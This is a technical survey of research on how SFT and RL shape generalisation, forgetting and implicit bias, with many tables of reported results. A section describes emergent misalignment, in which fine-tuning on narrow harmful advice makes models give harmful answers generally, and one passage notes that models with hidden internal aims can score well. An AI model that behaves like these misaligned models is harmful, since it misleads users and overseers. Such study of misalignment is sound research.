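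Suppose a question has two correct answers, B and C, and a language model gives B three times as often as C. Training the model to imitate C lowers the probability of B, because cross-entropy treats every answer other than the target as wrong. Reinforcement learning (RL) that rewards correct answers raises the probability of both, but it raises B three times as strongly because the model produces B three times as often. For the same reason, RL can't teach an answer the model never produces.

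For the last row, a developer samples answers from the starting model, discards the wrong ones and uses the rest for SFT. Three quarters of the remaining answers are B. The SFT step has the same direction as the RL step and is exactly 2.5 times as large, so at the start of training SFT and RL differ in direction only because their answers come from different sources.

SFT can also be written as RL. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) describes a proof by Yongliang Wu and colleagues that the SFT gradient is a policy gradient in which the given answer earns a reward of one divided by its probability. In the example, C has a probability of 0.1, so it earns 10. Multiplying the gradient by the probability cancels this reward and gives the same gradient as the loss $1-p$. On a competition mathematics test, ordinary SFT lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 6.68 to 2.48,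 while the reweighted version raised it to 8.56.

### How far each objective moves the model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new distribution $q$ is from the starting distribution $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y) \log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

A model that always answers C is at a distance of $\log(1/0.1)$, or about 2.30. The nearest distribution that is always correct drops A and keeps B and C in their original ratio, at probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. Its distance is $\log(1/0.4)$, or about 0.92.

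Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the nearest always-correct model, provided that each update fully fits the model's own correct answers and the class of models has a suitable shape. Small gradient steps don't meet the first condition. In the example, B's lead over C keeps growing because each step raises a correct answer's logit in proportion to that answer's probability. With exact gradient steps on the three logits, B is about 8 times as likely as C when the model is 90% correct, and 24 times as likely at 99%. In the limit, the model always answers B, at a distance of 1.20 from the starting model. That is much closer than always answering C, but SFT on the starting model's own correct answers would end closer still, at 0.92.

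Two 2026 papers prove that RL treats correct answers more evenly, but both assume a symmetric start, which pretrained models rarely have. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows for a linear classifier that even correct demonstrations can cause forgetting if they also teach a particular style, and that exact policy gradients avoid this. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that a one-layer transformer trained by RL learns all the correct answers equally. B and C in the example would also have stayed equally probable if they had started that way.

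### New rules for a familiar task

The best-known comparison is by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In their card game, the model has to combine four cards into a sum that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. The prompt always stated the current rule. Starting from the same Llama-3.2-Vision-11B checkpoint, which had already had some SFT, Chu and colleagues gave each method equal computation:

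| Test | Starting model | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new rule | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images, new rule | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text, new directions | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images, new directions | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards of a new colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation in new cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

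SFT made every result worse and RL improved every one, though RL's gains under the card game's new rule were small. Those gains also depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback. Accuracy on the text version rose by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 with one. RL failed completely when it started from the original model without SFT, and it couldn't fix a checkpoint that had already had too much SFT.

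Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, offer a simple explanation for the failure of SFT. If every training prompt states the same rule, a model that ignores the rule fits the data as well as one that reads it. To check this, they changed the rule in the prompt but scored the answers by the old one. These are their success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on the card game, in per cent:

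| Training | Old rule | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Five cards | New rule stated, old rule scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 68 |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT on written reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 | 0 |
| SFT on written reasoning, varied rules | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 | 0 |
| RL after brief SFT | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 | 0 |

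The first row fits almost perfectly with the explanation that the model was still following the old rule. Varying the rules helped a great deal when face cards counted as 5, but hardly at all when they counted as 11, 12 and 13. Written reasoning raised success to at least 86% under both new rules, without any change to the loss. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, did not show the same clear sign of following the old rule. Lin and colleagues also used the test results to select the best checkpoints, and their written reasoning came from a model that had been trained on the game with RL. So a model can learn a general skill from good examples through cross-entropy training, but RL helped to produce the examples used here.

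Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that short training can also make SFT look worse than it is. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written solutions. After one pass through the problems, the model had improved little outside mathematics and had become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% in coding and from 44.1% to 63.3% in graduate-level science. The model also became more likely to answer harmful requests. The experiment shows that SFT can generalise, but it had no RL model for comparison, so it doesn't show whether SFT generalises as well as RL.

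Hou and colleagues made the comparison more directly, in November 2026. They pointed out that RL usually trains on eight sampled answers per question, while SFT often gets one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning benchmarks, where it initially averaged 33.8:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| RL | 43.8 |
| SFT, one answer per question from a stronger model | 34.9 |
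| SFT, one answer per question from the RL-trained model | 38.7 |
| SFT, as many answers as RL, from the stronger model | 36.7 |
| SFT, as many answers as RL, from the RL-trained model | 43.7 |
| SFT, as many answers as RL, 90% from the RL-trained model | 44.4 |

With equal amounts of data, SFT caught up with RL only when most of the answers came from the RL-trained model. SFT's 0.6-point lead over RL is within the margin of error, and each condition had only one training run. On a second model, the best SFT mixture and RL also scored almost the same, at 42.6 and 42.5.

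Much of the apparent gap in reasoning between RL and SFT may be due to answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, SFT on one answer per question from the stronger model scored 1.1%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The model was probably giving answers in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise. Without MMLU-Pro and a variant of it, RL averages 44.7, and SFT with one answer per question from a 70:30 mixture of the two sources averages 44.5.

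### Forgetting and the model's own samples

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that a model already had. Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and RL to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and retention of old abilities. At the same performance on the new task, RL preserved more of the old abilities, even though the RL runs had no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model.

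They then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting, using a small network that had learned to classify digits and clothing. They trained it to label even digits with any even digit and odd digits with any odd digit, so each image had several correct answers. The KL divergence between the starting and trained models on this new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with at most 58% for measures of weight change and 55% for changes in the hidden features. In the language models, KL explained 71%.

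Two further experiments suggest that SFT can limit forgetting as well as RL does if it has suitable training targets. SFT on the correct labels closest to the digit network's original predictions caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model gave the same trade-off as RL.

Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own samples and makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately by comparing four objectives on the science questions. Training only on the model's own correct answers, resampled as it learned, worked about as well as full RL. Training on answers from outside the model, with wrong ones as negative examples, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The three-answer example explains the first result, since keeping only the correct samples leaves the expected step unchanged.

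*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes RL's advantage to training on the model's own samples, but adds that the samples have to be fairly recent. SFT using only answers from the starting model did not prevent forgetting as well as RL did, but generating new answers at every epoch reduced forgetting substantially. The three-answer example can't explain this, perhaps because it has only one question, while real models share parameters across many.

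The law linking KL to forgetting has held up less well. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found the expected positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on another, with only six data points per dataset. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models had drifted almost equally far by a measure other than KL, but one retained 95% of its earlier performance and the other 83%. The law and the theorem also use opposite directions of KL, since Shenfeld and colleagues measure forgetting with $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ but prove their theorem for $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) narrows this gap by analysing both directions for models with the same success rate. In the three-answer example, keeping B and C in their original ratio minimises both divergences.

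In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) tested whether training a model on its own samples matters. They trained small student models to match a larger teacher's probabilities for each next token, and separately varied whether the student or the teacher generated the text, which direction of KL divergence the student minimised, and the learning rate.

The learning rate had by far the largest effect on forgetting. Regardless of who wrote the text, scores on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11 to 14 at the higher rate. The direction of KL mattered more for accuracy on the new task. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})$ gave 71 to 73% in every condition, while the reverse direction gave 35 to 72%. Using the student's own text did improve results on a harder version of an arithmetic task by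 10 to 15%.

These results are compatible with those of Shenfeld and colleagues, who also varied the learning rate and still found a difference. In their experiments, any correct answer earned the reward, and sampling from the model favoured the correct answers it was already more likely to give. Training on a teacher's probabilities leaves much less freedom, because the student has to match the same target whichever model generates the text. The source of the answers should therefore matter most when many different solutions satisfy the objective. Piskorz and colleagues' students had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

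### What test scores leave unknown about features

A model that plays by the old card rule may have lost the ability to represent the new one, or it may represent the new rule without using it. Either way, it would give the same wrong answers. In the Dominoes experiment, a network's hidden layers contained information about the vehicles that its final layer largely did not use, and a fine-tuned language model could be in a similar state. Good scores are also ambiguous, because models with different internal aims can give the same answers. This possibility is central to arguments about deceptive models.

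Shenfeld and colleagues compared how their models represented unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means that nearby paragraphs keep the same relations, RL scored 0.94 and SFT 0.56, at similar accuracy on the new task. SFT therefore reorganised the representations more, but the scores don't show which features it changed or whether those changes caused the forgetting. According to *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), earlier research suggests that fine-tuning often modifies existing mechanisms instead of replacing them. To establish whether a mechanism matters, researchers have to alter it and see whether the behaviour changes.

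### Why narrow bad advice produces general misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The training data fit "give bad medical advice" and "give harmful answers" equally well, but supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually produces the more general behavior. This result surprised most of the experts surveyed before it became public.

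A very small change inside a model can cause emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* produced it with a single rank-1 adapter, an added weight matrix that reads one direction in the model's features and writes to another. It also produced the effect in models with only half a billion parameters. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a direction in one misaligned model's features. Removing that direction from other misaligned models, trained on different data, suppressed much of their harmful behaviour. This is evidence that the models had come to use a similar internal feature.

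The same researchers asked why training finds the general solution in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026). They first showed that a narrow solution exists. When they added a penalty on changes to the model's answers in other fields, it learned to give bad medical advice and remained well behaved elsewhere. They then compared the two solutions on the original training data:

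- Efficiency is how low the training loss gets for a given size of weight change. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller change.
- Stability is how little the loss rises when random noise disturbs the learned weights. The general solution was less sensitive.

When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model moved back towards the general solution.

The efficiency measure resembles the regularisation path for linear models, which ranks solutions by the loss they achieve at a limited weight size. The cause may also be similar. Small weights favour features with large values, and pretraining may have left the model with a strong feature for harmful or careless answers in general but none for bad medical advice. However, the linear theorems don't cover language models, and the two measures describe solutions that training has already found. Nobody has yet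 used them to predict how a model trained on a new dataset will generalise.

Other work supports a link between fitting such data and general misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and dataset, and none produced both similar or lower training loss and better behaviour elsewhere. But the misalignment doesn't appear equally on all prompts. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that it appears more readily when the test prompts are structured like the training prompts. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that just lengthening the prompts in the standard test substantially changes the measured rate of misalignment, so a model that looks narrowly misaligned on one set of prompts may look generally misaligned on another.

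## Tests of whether training follows a preference order over models

The work on emergent misalignment uses an efficiency measure to rank two solutions after training has found both. A stronger claim is that a single ranking of models is fixed before training, and that training on any dataset returns the highest-ranked model that fits it. With such a ranking, we could predict what a model will learn from new data without training it.

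Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, make the question precise. For a given architecture, loss and starting point, they ask whether there is a function $R$ of the parameters such that, whenever gradient descent reaches zero loss, its end point solves

$$\min_\theta R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to } L(\theta) = 0$$

The function $R$ must be the same for every dataset. If it could depend arbitrarily on the data, the claim would be trivially true, since one could set $R$ to 0 for whatever model training returned and to 1 for all others.

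One can test whether training follows a fixed ranking of models by looking for ties. Suppose models A and B both fit two datasets, and training returns A on the first and B on the second. Then neither model can rank above the other, so $R$ must take the same value at both. A ranking can include a few such ties, but if they connect every model to every other, $R$ has the same value for all models and doesn't rank them.

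### Where a ranking exists

For linear models, training does follow a preference order. With squared error, $R$ is the distance from the starting weights. With logistic loss on separable data, $R$ is the length of the weight vector, provided that "fits" means a margin of at least 1 on every example.

Vardi and Shamir extend the first result to a single neuron that computes $\sigma(w \cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is strictly increasing. Because $\sigma$ has an inverse, matching a target $y$ is equivalent to the linear condition $w \cdot x = \sigma^{-1}(y)$. Each gradient step is still a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the Pythagoras argument for linear models applies and training ends at the exact fit nearest to the initial weights.

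Even where a ranking exists, it depends on the whole training procedure, not just the loss. The size of the initial weights matters under squared error too. Vardi describes a network that builds each coefficient of a linear function as $u^2 - v^2$. Every $u$ and $v$ starts at the same number $\alpha$, so all the coefficients start at zero. A tiny $\alpha$ leads to the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, and a huge $\alpha$ leads to the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. For a single example (1, 2) with target 2, the resulting coefficients are (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.8), respectively. Only the second model uses the first feature, although both had the same loss, data and initial function.

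The learning rate can have a similar effect. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ cannot settle at a minimum where the curvature of the loss exceeds $2/\eta$, so large steps exclude some zero-loss models. Vardi cites a diagonal network for which training with large steps minimises the sum of absolute coefficients, while training with small steps minimises the Euclidean norm.

### A single ReLU neuron

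With a ReLU in place of a strictly increasing function, the ranking disappears. Vardi and Shamir prove this with a family of three-example datasets:

| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| (3, -1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, $\gamma$, $\gamma$) | 0 |

The weights $(5, -1, s)$ fit all three examples for every $s \le 0$. The first two outputs are 16 and 18, and the third is zero because the ReLU receives $\gamma(s - 1)$, which is never positive. Changing $\gamma$ only changes the size of the third input. Under gradient flow from zero weights, however, $s$ ends at 0 for $\gamma = 0$, at about -0.04 for $\gamma = 1$, at about -0.11 for $\gamma = 2$ and at about -0.21 for $\gamma = 5$. (Vardi and Shamir treat the ReLU as active at zero, since otherwise training would never start.)

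The differences come from an early phase of training. At first the second weight rises above zero, which makes the third output positive. The target for that output is zero, so training lowers the second and third weights. Later the first two examples move the second weight towards -1, the neuron's output on the third example becomes zero, and that example stops contributing to the gradient. The first two inputs have a zero in the third position, so the third weight keeps the value it had when the third example stopped contributing.

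All four end points fit all four datasets, so $R$ must be equal at all of them. Rotating the inputs rotates the end points, and multiplying the targets by a constant scales the end points. $R$ therefore has the same value at any weight vector and at the vectors reached from it by a short perpendicular step, whose length is a fixed fraction of the vector's own. Two nearby vectors of equal length can reach the same third vector by such steps, so $R$ is equal at both, and a chain of these pairs connects all vectors of that length. Each perpendicular step also makes the vector slightly longer, so repeated steps connect short vectors to long ones. Vardi and Shamir conclude that, with three or more input features, $R$ is constant everywhere except possibly at zero.

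This rules out every fixed function of the weights, however complicated, but it doesn't show that the weights are unpredictable. At $\gamma = 5$, the trained weights are less than 0.1% longer than the shortest exact fit, so "training finds the shortest fit" is an excellent approximation, though not exactly true.

Vardi and Shamir also prove a general bound. For any activation that never decreases, gradient flow never moves the weights farther from any exact fit. The final weights are therefore at least as close to the shortest fit $w^*$ as the zero start was, and the triangle inequality gives

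$$\|w(\infty)\| \le 2\,\|w^*\|$$

So length still gives a coarse ranking. If one exact fit is more than twice as long as another, training that starts from zero won't produce the longer one.

The next simplest network adds an output weight $v$ and computes $v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$. Gradient flow keeps $\|w\|^2 - v^2$ constant, so a run that starts near zero ends with the two layers balanced, $v = \|w\|$. A ranking can place balanced weights above others, but Vardi and Shamir show that it must rank all non-zero balanced weights equally. Their result rests partly on simulations in which they ran gradient descent from smaller and smaller starting values. The shift in the third coordinate persisted, and they assumed that it still persists in the limit as the starting values approach zero.

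Training can still follow the ranking if the data are restricted. Vardi reports a proof that two-layer ReLU networks reach the zero-loss weights of smallest norm if the training inputs are perpendicular and the initial weights are suitable. In the counterexample, the third input overlaps with the other two in the second coordinate. Without that overlap, there would have been no early phase to affect the final weights. How well a ranking by norm predicts what a real network learns probably depends on how often examples interact this way, switching a neuron on and later off.

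### Matrix factorisation

Researchers often study implicit bias by training a model to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. The model is a product of two or more trainable matrices, in effect a linear network with several outputs. Training minimizes squared error on only the known entries. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent starting from very small values finds the completion with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values).

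Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, disprove a much broader hypothesis with a matrix that has one missing entry, $x$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every common matrix norm, including the nuclear norm, is smallest at $x = 0$. For any norm, the completions whose norm is close to the minimum have $x$ within a bounded range.

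The determinant of the completed matrix is $x \cdot 0 - 1 \cdot 1 = -1$. But if the layers start out balanced, gradient flow never changes the sign of the determinant of the product. If the determinant starts positive, the product of the diagonal entries stays larger than the product of the off-diagonal entries. As the loss falls, the off-diagonal product approaches 1 and the bottom right entry approaches 0, so $x$ has to grow without limit, and every norm goes to infinity with it.

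For common random starts, the determinant is positive half the time. The theorem doesn't cover the other half, where nothing forces $x$ to grow. The case survives small changes to the data, which makes it less artificial in one respect. If the bottom right entry is 0.01 instead of 0, a run with a positive determinant that fits the data must end with $x$ at 100 or more, while minimising the nuclear norm would put $x$ near 0.

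Training does reduce the second singular value. At $x = 0$ both singular values are 1, and at $x = 10$ they are about 10.1 and 0.1. The effective rank, a continuous version of rank based on how evenly the singular values share their total, falls from 2 to about 1.06. Razin and Cohen therefore suggest that training favours low rank over small norm. Rank itself cannot be the function $R$ here, since every exact completion has rank 2 and so all would tie. Approximate rank instead refers to how close a matrix is to one of lower rank.

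This weaker ranking has some support in factorisation problems. Vardi describes evidence that gradient flow from an infinitesimal initialisation behaves like a greedy procedure for finding low-rank solutions, though nobody has written down an explicit $R$. Razin and Cohen found a similar tendency when they trained factorisations of tensors, which are arrays with more than two dimensions. They prove that the loss reaches zero for two layers and an initialisation proportional to the identity matrix, but rely on simulations for other depths and initialisations. The tendency doesn't carry over directly to ReLU networks. Vardi cites a result that with squared error, gradient flow on two-layer ReLU networks and small datasets has no bias towards low-rank weight matrices.

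### Trading fit against complexity

The function $R$ only breaks ties among models that fit perfectly. Bayesian inference can also favor a simpler model over one that fits better. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) explains how this works in singular learning theory. Sumio Watanabe developed this framework for models such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function.

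A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over parameters and reweights it by how well each setting predicts the data. Take a region of parameter space around a good solution with average loss $\ell$. For $n$ examples, its share of the resulting posterior distribution satisfies

$$-\log(\text{share}) \approx n\,\ell + \lambda \log n + \text{constant}$$

The constant is the same for all regions, up to smaller terms. The local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, measures complexity and is lower for solutions in broad basins, where many nearby settings do almost equally well.

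The first term grows faster than the second, so the posterior eventually favours the solution that fits better, but this can take many examples. Suppose an accurate solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a $\lambda$ 5 higher. With 1,000 examples, the accurate solution has an advantage of 10 from its fit and a penalty of 34.5 for its complexity, so the posterior overwhelmingly favours the simple one. With 10,000 examples, the advantage is 100 and the penalty is 46, so the order reverses. The two balance at about 4,200 examples. The formula resembles the compression account of Marty and colleagues, except that the complexity penalty here rises with the logarithm of $n$.

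Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that, before the reversal, a finite dataset could favour a simplified version of the intended behaviour, even if the intended behaviour is the unique optimum on unlimited data. This is a preference order of a kind, but it changes with the amount of data and with the distribution that generated the examples. $\lambda$ depends on that distribution, so one cannot compute it once for each model and reuse it on other tasks.

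Gradient descent does not necessarily find the solutions that the posterior favours. The posterior depends on the volume of good solutions across the whole parameter space, while gradient descent follows a single path from one starting point. Their results can match in a linear model, such as one whose two weights must add up to 1 and have independent Gaussian priors of equal width. Each gradient step leaves the difference between the weights unchanged, so runs that start from random draws from the prior end up distributed exactly like the posterior.

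In the matrix completion problem, training does not follow the preference order of a posterior with a Gaussian prior on the factors. That posterior would favour moderate values of the missing entry $x$, because large values require large weights. Gradient flow with a positive starting determinant cannot reach completions with moderate $x$, so the magnitude of $x$ grows without bound.

Some evidence suggests that the Bayesian picture is still a useful guide. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite work by Carroll and colleagues on small transformers that learn to solve regression problems from examples in their input. Training first approached a general solution with a lower estimated $\lambda$, then moved to one that memorised the training tasks, with a higher $\lambda$. A Bayesian posterior would also shift from the first solution to the second as the number of training examples $n$ grows. But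 training steps are not equivalent to training examples, and nobody has a general rule for converting between them.

### Reweighting the examples

Importance weighting multiplies the loss on chosen examples, usually to compensate for groups that are rarer in training than in use. It can also be used to test whether training follows a fixed ranking of models. Weights don't change which models fit the data, so if training returns the highest-ranked model that fits, changing the weights shouldn't change the result.

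In the dataset with label-times-input vectors $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (2, 1)$, weighting $b$ by 100 is equivalent to including 100 copies of it. So, as before, the ratio $r$ of the model's weight on feature 2 to its weight on feature 1 stays at 0 in the limit of logistic loss, moves from 0.15 to 0.49 under the $1/m$ tail, and stays at -1 under squared error.

The exponential tail explains why the logistic limit doesn't move. For the exponential loss,

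$$Q\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log Q)}$$

so a weight of $Q$ has the same effect as demanding a margin larger by $\log Q$. For $Q = 100$ that is 4.6, which matters a great deal when margins are around 5 and hardly at all when they are around 1,000.

For polynomial tails, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, show that gradient descent converges to the direction $u$ of unit length that minimises

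$$\sum_n \frac{Q_n}{(u \cdot z_n)^{p}}$$

where $z_n$ is the label times the input, $Q_n$ is the example's weight and the loss falls like $m^{-p}$. This is an explicit ranking of directions, but the weights and the training data are part of it.

Lai and Muthukumar calculate how much an example's weight $Q_n$ changes its margin $m_n$ when the training inputs are perpendicular and equally long. Each margin is then proportional to $Q_n m_n^{-(p+1)}$, so $m_n$ is proportional to $Q_n^{1/(p+2)}$. Raising an example's weight from 1 to 1,000 increases its margin only tenfold when $p = 1$ and less than doubles it when $p = 10$.

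The same cube root appears in a theorem by Wang and colleagues about two clusters of points, one per class, with $\tau$ times as many training examples in the first as in the second. They prove that giving the rare class a weight of about $\tau^3$, rather than the standard $\tau$, brings the test error towards zero as the problem grows. In the same setting, if the imbalance is severe enough, the max-margin solution misclassifies at least one in eight test examples.

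#### Experiments with neural networks

In 2019, Byrd and Lipton reported that the weights in weighted cross-entropy end up having no effect on large networks trained without regularisation. Xu, Ye and Ruan later explained this theoretically using the max-margin results. Wang and colleagues tested whether a loss with a polynomial tail would change this. Their loss is logistic for margins $m$ below 1 and falls like $1/m$ above 1.

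They used two tasks. One was to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 photographs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in training. The other was hair colour in CelebA, with a 2% sample of the training images in which the smallest group had only 33. The test sets were balanced. The "stronger weights" are the standard ones raised to the power 1.5 for cats and dogs and 2 for CelebA. The figures are average test accuracies in per cent over ten runs:

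| Training | Cats and dogs, cross-entropy | Cats and dogs, $1/m$ tail | CelebA, cross-entropy | CelebA, $1/m$ tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the end, no weights | 60.5 | 56.4 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| To the end, weights | 57.8 | 60.4 | 79.3 | 80.7 |
| To the end, stronger weights | 57.4 | 63.0 | 78.7 | 82.7 |
| Stopped early, weights | 62.5 | 63.4 | 84.9 | 84.0 |
| Stopped early, stronger weights | 61.2 | 63.5 | 85.1 | 85.9 |

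When training continued past perfect accuracy on the training set, weights helped the $1/m$ loss on both tasks but did not help cross-entropy, which agrees with the linear theory. The practical gain is smaller than the improvement from adding weights to the $1/m$ loss, because without weights that loss did worse than cross-entropy. The weighted $1/m$ loss beat unweighted cross-entropy by 2.5 points on cats and dogs and 3.1 on CelebA.

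The weights also made some difference to the networks trained with cross-entropy. On cats and dogs, accuracy fell by 2.7 points, about three times the standard error of the difference. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the large variation between runs, but it could also be a real effect of finite training, since these networks were far from the limit the theorem describes.

Early stopping made a larger difference on CelebA than the choice of loss did. With standard weights, it raised cross-entropy's accuracy by 5.6 points. Wang and colleagues didn't report early-stopped runs without weights, so it's unclear how much of the gain depended on weighting.

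The two-example dataset suggests why stopping early could restore the effect of weights. Under the exponential loss, giving $b$ a weight of $Q$ raises the limit of the weight on feature 2 from 0.46 to $\log(1 + 3Q)/3$, which is 1.90 for $Q = 100$. The ratio $r$ still approaches 0, but it falls to 0.1 at about $t = 2 \times 10^8$ instead of about $t = 100$, where $t$ is again the number of steps times the learning rate. Weighting $b$ would therefore affect which features this model uses for any realistic length of training.

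A penalty on large weights has a similar effect, because it keeps the margins small enough that $\log Q$ still matters. If the penalty keeps $w_1 + w_2$ at 2, weighting $b$ by 100 raises $r$ from 0.11 to 0.48. Byrd and Lipton had already found that strong regularisation partly restores the effect of weighting examples in real networks, but the networks then no longer fit every training example.

#### Changing the margins instead

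Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, analyse losses that keep the exponential tail but change the solution gradient descent converges to. One such loss divides the margins of each class $y$ by a constant $\delta_y$. Gradient descent then converges to the smallest weights that give every example of class $y$ a margin of at least $\delta_y$. Doubling $\delta_y$ for a rare class doubles the margin required of its examples, however large the margins become, whereas importance weighting only adds a fixed amount to the margin.

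Mor and Carmon show that, for data in Gaussian clusters, plain cross-entropy does badly on rare classes because noise from the many examples of common classes dominates the rare classes' weights. Setting the $\delta_y$ well fixes this, as does subtracting a suitable constant from each class's logit after training. Building such constants into the loss has no effect in the limit, for the same reason that loss weights have none.

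For linear models, reweighting tests clearly show that squared error from a zero start and logistic loss in the limit of training are consistent with a fixed ranking of models, while losses with polynomial tails are not. Experiments on neural networks suggest the same pattern, but they measure classifier accuracy, which is only indirect evidence of which model training selected.

### A revealed-preference test

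Economists infer what people want from how their choices change with prices. *Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) applies this method to a neural network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The loss function takes the place of prices, and the choice is how much information the trained network extracts from each image.

One test used a version of CheXNeXt, a well-known medical classifier, retrained on 112,120 X-rays, of which about 1.3% were labeled as pneumonia. The loss was cross-entropy with weight $\beta$ on pneumonia cases and $1 - \beta$ on the rest. At $\beta = 0.99$, a missed case counts 99 times as much as a false alarm of the same confidence. The predictions of several networks were averaged to reduce noise, and all measurements used images that those networks had not seen in training.

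Their first condition is that no relabelling of the scores lowers the loss. If the true probability of pneumonia for some group of images is $q$, the best score under the weighted loss is

$$\frac{\beta q}{1 - \beta - q + 2\beta q}$$

For $\beta = 0.99$ and $q = 0.01$ this is 0.5, so a well-trained network should give an image with a 1% chance of pneumonia a score of 50%. The networks followed this formula closely at all the weights tested. One can therefore convert scores back into probabilities and compare what networks trained with different weights have learned.

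#### Choosing the best feasible model

The simplest hypothesis is that a fixed set of models is within reach and that training returns whichever has the lowest loss. If so, the network trained with a given $\beta$ should do at least as well on its own loss as networks trained with other values. The average losses, multiplied by 100 and computed after converting the scores, were as follows:

| Loss used for scoring | Trained with $\beta = 0.7$ | Trained with $\beta = 0.9$ | Trained with $\beta = 0.99$ |
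|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.7$ | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| $\beta = 0.9$ | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| $\beta = 0.99$ | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

The network trained with $\beta = 0.7$ was best in every row. Even someone who cares 99 times as much about missed cases would do better to train with the lower weight and convert the scores afterwards. The differences are less than half a per cent, but Caplin and colleagues reject the hypothesis with p = 0.0014.

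The networks were tested on held-out images, but training lowers the loss on training images. The result therefore doesn't rule out that each network was the best available on its own training loss and that the networks just generalised differently. At $\beta = 0.99$, roughly 1,400 pneumonia images carry more than half the total weight in the loss. A network that depends so heavily on so few images may well generalise less well to new ones.

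#### Adding a cost of learning

Under the second hypothesis, each model has a fixed penalty, and training minimises the sum of loss and penalty. The penalty stands for anything that makes training stop short of the best model, such as early stopping or a learning-rate schedule that responds to the loss. It need not correspond to computing time or energy.

A suitable set of penalties exists if no reassignment of the trained networks among the loss functions would lower the total loss. Each network has the same penalty under every loss function, so reassigning the networks doesn't change the sum of the penalties. For example, swapping the networks trained with $\beta = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.99$ raises the first loss by more than it lowers the second, so that pair is consistent with the hypothesis.

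The other critical pair only just passes. Exchanging the networks for 0.7 and 0.9 raises one loss by 2.548 × 10⁻⁵ and lowers the other by 2.529 × 10⁻⁵. Only 53% of Caplin and colleagues' random resamples satisfied the full condition. They note that any other assignment of the three networks to the three losses would have failed, so the test could have rejected the hypothesis. Still, passing by such a narrow margin is weak evidence for it.

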